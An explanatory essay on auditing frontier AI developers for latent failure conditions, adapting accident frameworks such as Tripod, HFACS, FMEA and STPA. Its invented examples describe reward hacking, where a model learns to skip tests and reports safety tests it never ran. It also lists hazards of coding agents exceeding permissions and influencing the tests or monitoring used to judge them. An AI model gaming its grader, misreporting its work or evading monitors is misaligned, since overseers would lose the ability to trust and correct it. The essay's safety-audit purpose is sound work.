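# Auditing frontier AI training and deployment for latent failure conditions before an incident

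## What is a latent failure condition, and what does an audit before an incident look for?

A latent failure condition is a weakness in an organisation, a technical system or a working process that does no harm until some event combines with it. For example, if nobody has the job of answering an alarm, that gap can last for years because the alarm rarely goes off. The concept comes from the study of industrial and transport accidents. Safety researchers now apply it to frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train and deploy the most capable AI models. A pre-incident audit is a structured examination of a developer's systems, records and practices for such weaknesses before harm occurs.

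### Active failures and latent conditions

The vocabulary comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied disasters such as the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) divides the human part in such disasters into active and latent failures. Active failures are errors and rule violations with an immediate adverse effect, usually committed by people at the controls, such as pilots and train drivers. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damaging consequences may lie dormant for a long time. They become evident only when they combine with a local trigger, which may be an active failure, a technical fault or an unusual state of the system. Their defining feature is that they were in the system well before anyone could have recognised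 the start of an accident. Their most likely sources are designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff.

Reason later replaced the term "latent failures" with "latent conditions". *Good and bad reasons*, Larouzee and Le Coze's (2020) history of his models, traces the change to advice from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, who pointed out that a decision can create a latent condition without being an error. An auditor who searches only for errors would therefore miss some latent conditions. For example, a manager who moves two engineers from monitoring to product work may be making a defensible choice, but the move still leaves a gap in monitoring.

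Latent conditions do damage in two ways, according to Reason (2000) in *Human error*, a short article for doctors. They provoke errors in the workplace, as fatigue and understaffing do, and they leave long-lasting holes in the defences, such as alarms nobody trusts or procedures nobody can follow. Any pre-incident audit relies on another claim in the article, that people can identify and remedy latent conditions before an adverse event, even though the specific forms of active failures are often hard to foresee.

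Reason's evidence, which he cited in 1990, came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that had analyzed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. Reason calculated that at least 92% of these causes were man-made, but operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. Most of the others were traced to maintenance or management decisions. These figures are useful for showing where causes originate, but they don't show whether anyone could have found the causes beforehand, because the analysts were working backwards from events that had already happened.

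### The Swiss cheese model

Reason's Swiss cheese model is his best-known picture of how the two kinds of failure combine. Hazardous technologies have many layers of defence, some engineered, such as automatic shutdowns, and others dependent on people or procedures. Each layer has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, but these holes keep opening, closing and moving. For example, a sensor may be out of service on Tuesday and back on Wednesday. A hole in one layer normally causes no harm, because the next layer stops whatever comes through. Harm follows when holes in many layers momentarily line up and a hazard passes through them all. Active failures tend to open holes briefly, while latent conditions can keep them open for years.

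Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and one of the critics whom Larouzee and Le Coze discuss, objected that the picture assumes the barriers are independent. Suppose that each of four safeguards lets through one hazard in ten. If they fail independently, one hazard in 10,000 gets past all four. If a single fault makes all four miss the same hazards (a common-cause failure), as many as one in ten may get through. An auditor who counts safeguards without checking for shared causes of failure could therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

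Reason conceded that no experiment could refute the model, and said he had never intended it as that kind of scientific theory. It is best used as a guide to where to look. Other accident frameworks direct attention elsewhere. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, the assumptions in an accident model shape how an analysis is done and, through that, its results.

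### An example from a trading firm

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million through about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in the software that sent its orders to market, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. If activated, the old code would now keep sending orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. In late July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg, but a technician failed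 to install it on one of eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On 1 August orders carrying the switch reached the eighth server and activated the old code, which turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades. Knight's other safeguards also failed. Before the market opened, its system had sent staff 97 e-mails with an error message that named Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not automatically stop trading. The main monitoring tool needed a person to watch it, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.

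The old code, the missing procedure and the unconnected limit were all latent conditions. The technician's slip is harder to classify because it looks like an active failure but had no effect for a few days, until an ordinary order arrived. Reason had similar trouble with his categories. After studying Challenger and other accidents, he accepted that a catastrophe can occur without any active error. For an auditor, the exact label matters less than being able to inspect a weakness before an accident, and most of these could have been inspected long before. In any year after 2005, someone with access to the servers could have asked what would happen if something called the unused code, and could have answered without predicting the new software of 2012.

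Daniel Hawke, an SEC enforcement official quoted in Finance Magnates, drew much the same lesson. He said brokers must look at each component of each system and ask what would happen if it malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. This is sound advice, but it is easier to follow for a component that has already failed than for one that hasn't.

### Where latent conditions can sit in a developer's pipeline

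A frontier model reaches its users through a series of steps called a pipeline. First, staff gather and filter enormous quantities of text, code and other data. In pretraining, a computing cluster adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of that data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In evaluation, staff measure what the model can do and how it behaves, including whether it could help someone cause serious harm. Release is the decision to offer the model to customers, with safeguards such as filters and usage limits. Live service is everything after release, including monitoring and updates.

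Developers use models internally between evaluation and release, and often during both. This use is easy to overlook because no customer is involved. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* describes coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with light human oversight between steps. Inside developers, these agents have access to production infrastructure, research pipelines, and potentially the systems that train and evaluate future models. A fault at this stage can therefore affect how later models are trained and evaluated. Outsiders are poorly placed to notice such a fault. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that they can see little of how companies use their most capable models internally.

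Three invented but plausible examples show what a latent condition might look like here.

- **Technical, in reinforcement learning.** A grader for programming exercises gives full marks whenever the test program finishes without an error, even if it never ran a test. The scores are right for as long as the model makes real attempts. Once a model happens on a way to finish early, training rewards the trick. Researchers call this reward hacking: a high score earned in a way the designers did not intend.
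- **Procedural, between evaluation and release.** The developer's rules require safety tests on every candidate model, but do not require anyone to repeat them if staff adjust the model afterwards. The omission does no harm while late adjustments stay small.
- **Organisational, in internal use.** Warnings about the behaviour of coding agents go to a team whose manager also answers for the launch date. In a quiet month the team reads every warning. In the weeks before a launch, it does not.

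The organisational example follows a pattern that Reason described in 1990. Production work brings quick and unambiguous feedback, while feedback on safety is intermittent, often deceptive, and perhaps compelling only after a major accident. Organisations therefore tend to favour production when the two conflict in the short term, even if nobody is careless. The three conditions could also combine if a late round of training on the faulty grader taught the model a shortcut, the safety tests covered only the version before that round, and nobody read the warning from internal use.

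### How an audit differs from its neighbours

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject as rigorous verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of systems and practices against relevant standards, by third parties with deep access to non-public information. A search for latent conditions has to go further, because a developer may have made no claim about the weakness and no standard may mention it. Several other exercises overlap with such a search, and people often use their names loosely.

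| Exercise | What it examines | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | A model's behaviour on chosen tasks | How the tested version performed under the tested conditions |
| Red-team exercise | A model or system under deliberate attack by people playing the adversary | That a given attack works, or that this team found none in the time it had |
| Compliance check | Records and practices, against a written rule | Whether the developer met the rule |
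| Accident investigation | The events and conditions behind a known harm | Why that harm occurred, and what might prevent another like it |
| Pre-incident audit | Systems, records and working practices, and how they depend on one another | Which weaknesses exist at that date, and what events could turn them into harm |

Other kinds of review could miss the lack of a rule about repeat tests. A model evaluation would give accurate results for the earlier version, a red team would attack whichever version it received, and a compliance check would show that the developer had followed all its own rules. After an accident, investigators would probably notice the gap quickly, because they would compare the model that caused the harm with the model in the test report. A pre-incident audit has to make that comparison without an accident to prompt it.

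Evaluations are still needed, and an audit will usually draw on them. But treating a test of one part as a test of the whole is a mistake, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), an analysis of a generic developer reconstructed from public materials, gives the example of a delay in monitoring or intervention, which can make an otherwise valid control action ineffective. Tests of the model alone would not reveal the delay. One limit of audits is that their findings go out of date. Models, surrounding software and user behaviour change so often that Brundage and colleagues estimate an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit findings to state the conditions under which they are valid, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

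Developers may give auditors a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a broad claim, such as "employees can use this model without serious risk", into narrower claims and presents the evidence for each, so that a reader can see which claims have little or no support.

### Searching without an accident

Investigators have a great advantage over auditors because they know which accident to explain. They can work backwards from the harm to find which of an organisation's many imperfections mattered. Auditors must consider all the imperfections without a known accident to rank them by.

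Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004) argue in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* that latent conditions are often present all the time, and that only hindsight after an accident reveals which of them were dangerous. One of their cases is a Boeing 747 that ran off a wet runway in Bangkok in 1999. The official investigators found deficiencies in the airline's procedures and training for waterlogged runways. Young and colleagues accept those findings but argue that the captain's abrupt reversal of his own decision to abandon the landing was decisive. An investigation of any organisation will find room for improvement, and the improvements may have little to do with the next accident. They add that Reason came to share part of this worry, saying in two talks in 2003 that the presence of remote, "upstream" factors does not distinguish an accident from a normal day.

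A pre-incident audit could produce a long list of true findings without showing which to fix first. Reason saw this danger from the beginning, writing in 1990 that his idea would fail if people could identify latent failures only in retrospect. He wrote that it needed general indicators of system health that were clearly connected to accident rates across many kinds of system. Frontier AI has only a short history against which to check such indicators.

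An auditor still has some clues about where to look. One deficiency, such as poor training, can cause many different errors, and an auditor who finds it doesn't need to guess which error would have come next. Some latent conditions also lead to near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line’s ‘Sloppiness’* reported the inquiry's findings that the company had not reacted to five earlier known sailings with open doors, and that managers had dismissed a request for indicator lights on the bridge. An auditor who read those records before the disaster could have recognized the danger without hindsight. For Knight's unused code, by contrast, the first warning that the SEC order describes came at about 8:01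 on the morning of the accident, an hour and a half before the market opened.

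## Which accident-investigation frameworks can be turned into a search before the accident?

Safety researchers designed most accident frameworks to explain accidents that had already happened. To use one before an accident, an auditor needs another starting point, such as a bank of questions, a list of parts or a map of who controls what. Only some frameworks supply one, and for an auditor that matters more than how well they explain past accidents. Explaining accidents has generally been easier than predicting them. *Safety management systems from Three Mile Island to Piper Alpha* (Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the English and Dutch safety literature from 1979 to 1988 and found that by the end of the period, theories and models could explain disasters but could not predict the probabilities or scenarios of future ones.

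### Tripod

Tripod has one version for investigating accidents and another for looking for weaknesses beforehand. Hudson (2014), in *The Human Factor*, says the research began in 1987. Shell funded it, and the researchers included Reason and psychologists from Leiden University, among them Patrick Hudson himself. Their theory is close to Reason's but covers management in more detail. It holds that managers' decisions leave general weaknesses in the organisation, such as unclear procedures, which put people in situations where errors are likely. Jop Groeneweg, another Leiden psychologist, argues in *Hazard Analysis* (2011), part of the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, that managers cannot effectively control an employee's state of mind, such as being in a hurry, and should control the working environment instead.

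Tripod Beta traces a past accident to its underlying causes. According to the Energy Institute's *What is Tripod Beta?*, an analysis covers what happened, how and why. The investigator first draws the accident as a chain of trios, each made up of a hazard, the person or thing it affected, and the resulting event. The investigator then identifies the barriers that failed or were missing at each point. For each barrier, the investigator looks for the human action or decision that immediately caused the failure, what influenced the person responsible for it, and the organisational factors behind those influences.

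At Knight Capital, for example, the hazard was the old trading code, the thing affected was the firm's own account, and the event was a flood of unwanted trades. The error e-mails were one failed barrier. The immediate cause of that failure was that staff did not read them, and one influence on staff was that Knight had not designed the messages as alerts. An investigator would then look for an organisational factor behind that, perhaps that nobody was responsible for deciding which error messages needed a response.

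Tripod Delta can be applied before an accident. An auditor uses a questionnaire to measure how well the organisation controls 11 general failure types, which are broad categories of underlying cause. The table below condenses the definitions in the ILO Encyclopaedia and adds invented questions to show what each type might mean at an AI developer.

| General failure type | What it covers | Possible question for staff at an AI developer |
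|---|---|---|
| Design | Poor design of a whole plant or of single items | In the past three months, did you have to work around a design fault in the training software? |
| Hardware | Equipment and tools in poor condition or unavailable | In the past four weeks, was a monitoring tool down when you needed it? |
| Procedures | Procedures that are unhelpful, unavailable or hard to understand | In the past four weeks, did you use a release checklist written for an older system? |
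| Error-enforcing conditions | Working conditions that make mistakes more likely | In the past two weeks, did you approve a code change after more than ten hours at work? |
| Housekeeping | Poor housekeeping | In the past month, did you find an access key that nobody uses any more? |
| Training | Inadequate training or experience | In the past three months, did you handle a kind of alert you had no training for? |
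| Incompatible goals | Weak defence of safety against deadlines, budgets and other aims | In the past three months, did anyone shorten a safety test to meet a launch date? |
| Communication | Poor or absent lines of communication | In the past four weeks, did you hear of a change to a model only after it took effect? |
| Organisation | Poor management of projects or the company | In the past three months, did two teams each think the other owned a task? |
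| Maintenance management | Poor maintenance procedures | In the past month, did your team postpone an update to a safety filter? |
| Defences | Poor protection against hazardous situations | Has it been over six months since your team practised shutting down an agent? |

Groeneweg concedes that the last two are not strictly separate types, because maintenance management is a mixture of the others and defences matter only after something has gone wrong.

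Each of the 11 types has 20 yes-or-no questions, so a full profile takes 220 answers. A bad answer need not indicate any danger. Groeneweg gives the example of asking whether the employee recently went to a meeting that turned out to be cancelled, which is a small sign of poor communication. Employees answer anonymously and must explain their answers. For instance, someone who reports working with an outdated procedure must identify it and describe when they had to use it.

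To score a type, the auditor divides the number of desirable answers by the number of questions answered "yes" or "no", ignoring "don't know" and "not applicable". If ten of an employee's 16 usable answers about communication are desirable, the raw score is 62.5%. The auditor then converts it into a rank among comparable organisations. On the sample scale in the ILO Encyclopaedia, which dates from 1995 and drew on more than 250 organisations in Western Europe, 62.5% falls between the 70th and 85th percentiles. A high score here means good control, but Hudson plots a failure score, on which a high bar is bad, so anyone comparing two profiles should check the direction first.

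Groeneweg compares two organisations to show what a profile adds. One is tidy and well equipped, with all its safety devices in place, but scores below average on procedures, incompatible goals and error-enforcing conditions. The other scores average on everything. He considers the second one safer, and adds that a traditional audit might not show this. If he is right, an auditor who sees excellent monitoring tools at an AI developer should still check how rushed their users are.

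This approach has the advantage that nobody has to imagine the next accident. Hudson recalls that his team saw classical risk analyses as limited by the analysts' imagination, and based Tripod Delta on good practice instead. But the scoring would be hard to transfer to frontier AI. Groeneweg's colleagues drew their questions from a bank of several hundred, which he says they had tested extensively, and no such bank exists for AI developers. Even a score of 100 means only that an organisation is the best in its industry. A rank among a handful of developers carries little information, and if all of them neglect the same check, the ranking won't show it. Staff also cannot report what they don't know, so everyone who works with a faulty grader could answer all 220 questions honestly without revealing the fault.

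### HFACS and AcciMap

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turns Reason's theory into a set of labels for accident reports. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, developed it for aviation. Human error had played a part in 70 to 80% of civil and military aviation accidents, Shappell and Wiegmann noted, yet most reporting systems had no theory of error behind them, which made their databases hard to analyse. HFACS now has 19 categories at four levels:

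- Unsafe acts: skill-based errors, decision errors, perceptual errors, routine violations and exceptional violations.
- Preconditions for unsafe acts: the physical environment, the technological environment, adverse mental states, adverse physiological states, physical or mental limitations, poor crew coordination and poor personal readiness.
- Unsafe supervision: inadequate supervision, inappropriate planned operations, failure to correct a known problem, and violations by supervisors.
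- Organisational influences: resource management, organisational climate and organisational process.

An investigator starts with what the pilot or mechanic did and works up the levels, from active to latent failures. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Human Factors Checklist Provides Tool for Accident/Incident Investigation* (2001) labels only the unsafe acts as active. An air force that classifies many accidents this way can see, for example, that inadequate supervision keeps recurring.

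A Canadian air force tutorial, *HFACS Reading Assignement*, claims that people who know the "holes" HFACS describes can also detect and correct them before a mishap. This is only partly convincing. Without an accident there is nothing to classify, and the 19 categories become headings for a checklist. An auditor could still use a heading such as "failure to correct a known problem" to go through a developer's unresolved safety reports and ask why each is still open. This could be one of the most productive checks, because Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people often knew about the hazards behind major disasters beforehand but did not act on them. But a heading such as "resource management" gives an auditor no way to judge how few reviewers is too few, whereas after an accident an investigator can at least ask whether the shortage contributed to it.

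Near misses partly solve the problem. If a developer has 50 reports of coding agents exceeding their permissions, an auditor can classify each one and look for repeated causes, though the results will cover only what people noticed and reported. The categories also assume a human operator. When an agent deletes a file it should have kept, the auditor must either treat the agent as an operator, in which case "adverse physiological state" makes no sense, or record it under the technological environment, which may leave the level of unsafe acts empty. Human-factors researchers also criticize schemes of this type more broadly. The review *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* concludes that the field must shift its focus from individual error to the failure of whole systems.

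AcciMap goes further in that direction. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, argued that pressure to save money and effort gradually pushes work towards the limit of what is safe, often through decisions made separately and for good local reasons. Investigators using an AcciMap draw the decisions and events behind an accident on a diagram, with government at the top, then regulators, company management, supervisors and staff, and the physical process at the bottom. Arrows show which factors contributed to which. AcciMap has no fixed categories, and it includes government and regulators, which the standard HFACS levels leave out.

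Before an accident, an auditor lacks the evidence to draw the diagram's causal arrows. Investigators may be able to establish from records that the launch date caused the short safety test, but an auditor can only guess at this if the test hasn't happened yet. The layout is still useful for recording which people at each level make decisions that affect, say, the size of the monitoring team, and what they hear about the consequences. It is hard to know when to stop adding to the diagram. Hudson observes that an industrial accident can easily have more than 100 causes and that funding limits how many an investigation identifies. An auditor mapping a whole developer has an even larger diagram to draw, because there is no accident to narrow the scope.

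### Methods that start from a part that might fail

For decades, engineers have used another group of methods to anticipate accidents. These methods are based on the theory that accidents begin when a part fails or a process departs from its design, and that the consequences then spread.

In a fault tree, the analyst puts an unwanted event at the top and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. An "and" gate means all the failures below it must occur, while an "or" gate means any one is enough. An event tree runs in the opposite direction, starting from an initial failure and branching according to whether each safeguard works. A bow-tie diagram joins the two, with causes on the left, consequences on the right, and the moment when people lose control of the hazard in the middle. Investigators can use any of these to work out which path an accident took, and analysts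 can use them beforehand to estimate how likely a path is by multiplying the probabilities of its branches.

Kroll and colleagues see a danger in multiplying the probabilities. Organisations often combine low failure probabilities for individual components and then ignore the risk because the product is so small. Trusting such a probability without checking it, especially when it comes from the component's manufacturer, gives a false sense of control. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a monitor's miss rate if only the team that built the monitor has measured it. The tree may also leave out some paths. Swuste and colleagues recount that at Three Mile Island in 1979, a water pump failed, pressure rose in the primary cooling circuit, and radioactive gas escaped through a safety valve that someone had inadvertently left open. No safety analysis had identified that combination.

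A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is better at prompting people to think of unexpected cases. A team takes each step of a process, states what the designers intended, and applies a list of guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "late" and "other than". For the step in which test results go to the people who decide on a release, "no" prompts the team to consider missing results, and "late" to consider results that arrive after the decision. "Other than" could lead them to consider results for a different model from the one about to be released, which can happen if the developer has no rule about repeating tests after late adjustments. After an accident, investigators can use the same words to describe where a process departed from its intended course. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes as a limitation that HAZOP assumes well-defined steps with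 a clear design intent. The transfer of a test report fits that description, but much of training does not, because the designers express what they want from the model mainly as a score.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) uses a table with a row for each way a part could fail. Analysts commonly score each failure's severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, where 10 for detection means the failure would almost certainly go unnoticed. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number and deal with the highest numbers first. Here is a row for a grader that gives full marks to programs that never ran the tests, with scores from two imaginary analysts.

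| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | Grader for programming exercises |
| Failure mode | Gives full marks when no test has run |
| Cause | Checks only that the test program finished without an error |
| Effect | Training makes the model more likely to skip tests |
| Current control | Staff read 200 high-scoring attempts each week |
| Severity | Analyst A: 4. Analyst B: 9 |
| Occurrence | Analyst A: 2. Analyst B: 8 |
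| Detection | Analyst A: 3. Analyst B: 8 |
| Risk priority number | Analyst A: 24. Analyst B: 576 |

On severity, analyst A assumes that staff will notice a poor model and discard it, while analyst B assumes that the model will go into internal use and report safety tests it never ran. Neither analyst is being careless, because both outcomes could follow from the same fault in the grader.

A manufacturer can estimate occurrence from years of records on similar parts. A developer with a new grader has no such history, and the frequency of the failure will change during training. Suppose the untrained model finds the shortcut once in 100,000 attempts. In a run of a million attempts, that should happen about ten times, and every success makes the shortcut more likely on later attempts. An analyst who scores occurrence by the initial frequency will badly underestimate the eventual one.

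The shortcut also becomes easier to detect as the model uses it more often. If one in 1,000 high-scoring attempts uses it, a random sample of 200 has only about an 18% chance of containing an example. At one in 20, the sample will almost certainly contain one, but by then the model has learned the shortcut. Both estimates assume that the reviewer would recognise the shortcut.

The problem is worse for large-scale harm because, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* points out, catastrophic loss of control has no historical precedents from which to estimate a rate. The arithmetic is also flawed. If detection is equal, a failure with severity 10 and occurrence 2 gets the same number as one with severity 2 and occurrence 10, although the first could be a disaster and the second a nuisance. An auditor would do better to keep the written part of the row and drop the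 multiplied score. Having to write down the cause and the current control might prompt someone to open the grader's code.

### STAMP and its two uses

All these methods can miss accidents in which every part works as its designers specified. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that helped allocate extra care to high-risk patients in the United States, using the cost of patients' past care as a measure of how ill they were. Because of structural inequalities, Black patients had lower costs than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias and still missed this. An FMEA of the software might have found no fault, because the error was in what people had asked it to predict.

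Leveson, the critic of the Swiss cheese model, built her own framework, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), around such cases. In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control of a system, which can have several causes besides broken parts. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, gives commands to a process, receives information back, and has a model of the process's current state. Control can fail because a command is wrong or late, because information doesn't arrive, or because the model is out of date. For example, a safety team might believe that its monitor covers every coding agent in the company, when engineers began using a new one last week. The new agent would then go unmonitored even though the monitor works and the team is competent.

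After an accident, investigators apply the theory through CAST, or Causal Analysis based on System Theory. They draw the control structure as it was, find out how the controls failed to prevent the harm, and ask why each controller's decisions seemed reasonable at the time. Then they look for causes that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication or a change that nobody reviewed. In the Knight Capital case, the SEC's order describes how staff trying to stop the unwanted trades removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made matters worse because orders then activated the old code on those servers too. A CAST analyst would treat the removal as reasonable given what staff mistakenly believed about the system, and ask what information could have corrected that belief.

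Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) before an accident. It starts from the losses the organisation wants to avoid and looks for commands that could lead to them if given, withheld or mistimed. STPA is easier to turn into a forward search than HFACS because the control structure exists whether or not anything has gone wrong, and the analyst doesn't need a failure rate. An analyst could treat the faulty grader as a controller, with the score as its command, and list "gives full marks when the model has not done the task" as something to prevent. It would then be useful to ask how staff would find out if this happened. But someone would still have to read or test the grader to learn whether it has the fault.

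The analysis also depends on how the control structure is mapped. If engineers grant exceptions to the rules in a private chat and nobody mentions it, the chat will not appear on the map. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* acknowledges that two teams may map the same company differently. It argues that the method makes such judgements open to inspection, but this helps only if the developer lets someone inspect them.

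### When ordinary variation adds up

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from how people normally work. It is based on the idea that ordinary variations, each harmless alone, can combine to cause a failure. Suppose that reviewers usually take between an hour and a day to check an agent's code, and that agents submit work in bursts. If a large burst arrives when reviews are slow, a queue builds up and reviewers start approving changes after a glance. No rule has changed, and control may not have failed at any single moment. Investigators can use FRAM after an accident to reconstruct how the variations combined. To use it beforehand, an analyst describes how tasks depend on each other and looks for places where variations could combine. The analyst has to watch and interview people, since written procedures describe how work is supposed to go. FRAM's main weakness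 is that it sets no threshold for which combinations matter, and almost any two variations could interact somehow.

A rule that Hudson traces to studies for Shell Aircraft in 1992 supplies a crude threshold. Crews rated conditions such as weather, crew experience and time pressure as orange if marginal and red if unacceptable, and three oranges counted as a red. According to Hudson, people use up spare attention compensating for each marginal condition, and at three they have little left for anything unexpected. The reasoning could apply to a team of human reviewers in the week of a launch. It doesn't obviously apply to an automated filter, and there is no reason to think three would be the right number for an AI developer.

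### Comparing the frameworks

An auditor with limited time could reasonably begin with STPA, which covers the whole developer and needs no accident history. HAZOP and the written part of an FMEA suit clearly specified steps better, such as access controls or the handover of test results. Interviews or a short questionnaire in the style of Tripod Delta could then show whether people work the way the earlier analyses describe.

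| Framework | Theory of accidents | Evidence needed for a forward search | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripod (Beta after, Delta before) | General weaknesses in management create conditions for error | Staff answers to tested questions, and comparable organisations | Profile of 11 failure types | Technical faults unknown to staff, and weaknesses all peers share |
| HFACS | Organisation and supervision create preconditions for unsafe acts | Near misses, or records to check under each category | Classified reports or a checklist | How serious a weakness is, and errors by AI agents |
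| AcciMap | Decisions at many levels push work towards the limit of safety | Interviews and records from government down to staff | Map of decisions and influences | Detailed technical faults, and which influences matter |
| Fault tree, event tree, bow-tie | Failures combine along identifiable paths | List of failures and safeguards, with probabilities if available | Paths to and from an unwanted event | Paths nobody thought of, and harm without a failed part |
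| HAZOP | A process departs from its design intent | Clear description of each step | List of possible departures, with causes and effects | Steps without a clear intent |
| FMEA | Individual parts fail | List of parts, with failure records for the scores | Ranked table of failures | Interactions between working parts |
| STAMP (CAST after, STPA before) | Control of the system is inadequate | Accurate map of commands and information | Unsafe commands and ways they could arise | Controllers missing from the map, and unranked risks |
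| FRAM | Ordinary variations combine | Observation of how people really work | Map of tasks and possible interactions | Which interactions are likely, and faults with no visible variation |

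## What does a hazard analysis of a frontier AI developer find?

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of established system-safety methods on frontier AI as comparatively limited. One exception is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, in which Aurelio Carlucci and three colleagues analysed a developer whose engineers use an AI coding agent on the company's own software. They applied STPA, FRAM and STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which is used to find gaps in a written description of a system.

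Carlucci and colleagues analysed a hypothetical, composite developer. They based it on public documents, including the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports on particular models, and Californian and EU law, and made assumptions where the documents left gaps. For example, its delay of about 30 minutes before human review comes from OpenAI, while its review team, which reviews about 30 summaries a week, comes from Anthropic, so perhaps no real company has both.

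This imaginary developer has reasonably good safeguards. Automated monitors read the agent's work and pass suspicious cases to people. Staff review code before it enters the shared codebase, and at least some agents run in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what they can reach. Carlucci and colleagues wanted to know whether people could still lose control, that is, lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

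### Gaps in the public record

Fleming and Leveson (2015) designed STECA for air traffic control in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*. It analyzes new systems that exist only as a document about how people intend to run them. For each passage, the analyst asks who or what is acting and whether it gives commands, carries them out, responds to them or reports back, then combines the answers into a control structure. The analyst then looks for safety duties that nobody holds or that conflict with other goals, controllers who lack a command or the information they need, and controllers who could give inconsistent commands to the same process.

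In one American plan, for example, air traffic controllers had to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart and keep each aircraft on its agreed path. Fleming and Leveson found that these duties conflict if another aircraft is in the way, and derived a rule that keeping aircraft apart must come first. An earlier hazard analysis of the plan had listed "human error" as a cause, but a designer can't tell from that what to change.

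Frontier developers do not publish a document of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources. In the first pass, they used only companies' own publications and enacted law, and marked anything missing as absent instead of guessing. In the second, they compared the resulting requirements with outside research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts, and judged each one evidenced, violated or unknown. They treated every unknown as something for developers to disclose.

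The first pass produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in a model with 21 rows. Each row records who gives a command, what the command is, what it acts on and what information comes back. The public record is fairly detailed on everyday safeguards such as access controls, and most of the gaps there concern quantities, such as whether reviewers have enough time for the volume of code. It is much thinner on who sets policy. Four control actions have no named owner:

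- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model can reach
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model if confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, for imminent threats, 24 hours.

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires developers to assess risks and report incidents, so an outsider might reasonably expect to learn who does this work.

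The documents also describe safeguards that enforce a policy but don't establish who writes it. One is a list of commands that an agent may run without human approval. If someone keeps adding commands to the list, the safeguard will still work as designed but allow more and more commands. Code reviewers are unlikely to notice this because they look at one change at a time.

Carlucci and colleagues found that an executive responsible for safety can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but they found no one named with the authority to scale deployment back. This gap is only partial, because in another row of their analysis the same executive can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. The gap is clearer for a model already in use, since they list pausing or restricting it among the actions without an owner.

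Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may well have owners for all these tasks and not name them in public. In air traffic control, by contrast, a gap in the document was a gap in the only system that existed. An auditor can best use the 50 gaps as a list of questions to ask inside the company, such as who can pause a model at three in the morning and when that person last did it or practised it. If employees name different people, the auditor has found a latent condition.

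### STPA step by step

STPA starts from a list of losses. Carlucci and colleagues chose six and concentrated on two: the loss of intellectual property, and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or codebase. The other four concern ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, and legal standing. All six are losses to the developer. They treat society as a separate, higher-level system, which keeps the analysis manageable but leaves out direct harm to the public. An auditor acting for the public would have to add those harms at the start, because everything later in the analysis traces back to the losses.

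The analyst next lists hazards, the states of the system that would lead to a loss if outside conditions were bad enough. Carlucci and colleagues identified eight:

- The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- AI-generated work enters the codebase without effective independent checks.
- Only automated tools filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person.
- Safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy.
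- Staff give the agent a problem outside the range for which anyone has validated it.
- The agent works faster than people can detect a problem and intervene.
- The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that people use to judge it.
- Technical dependencies prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version.

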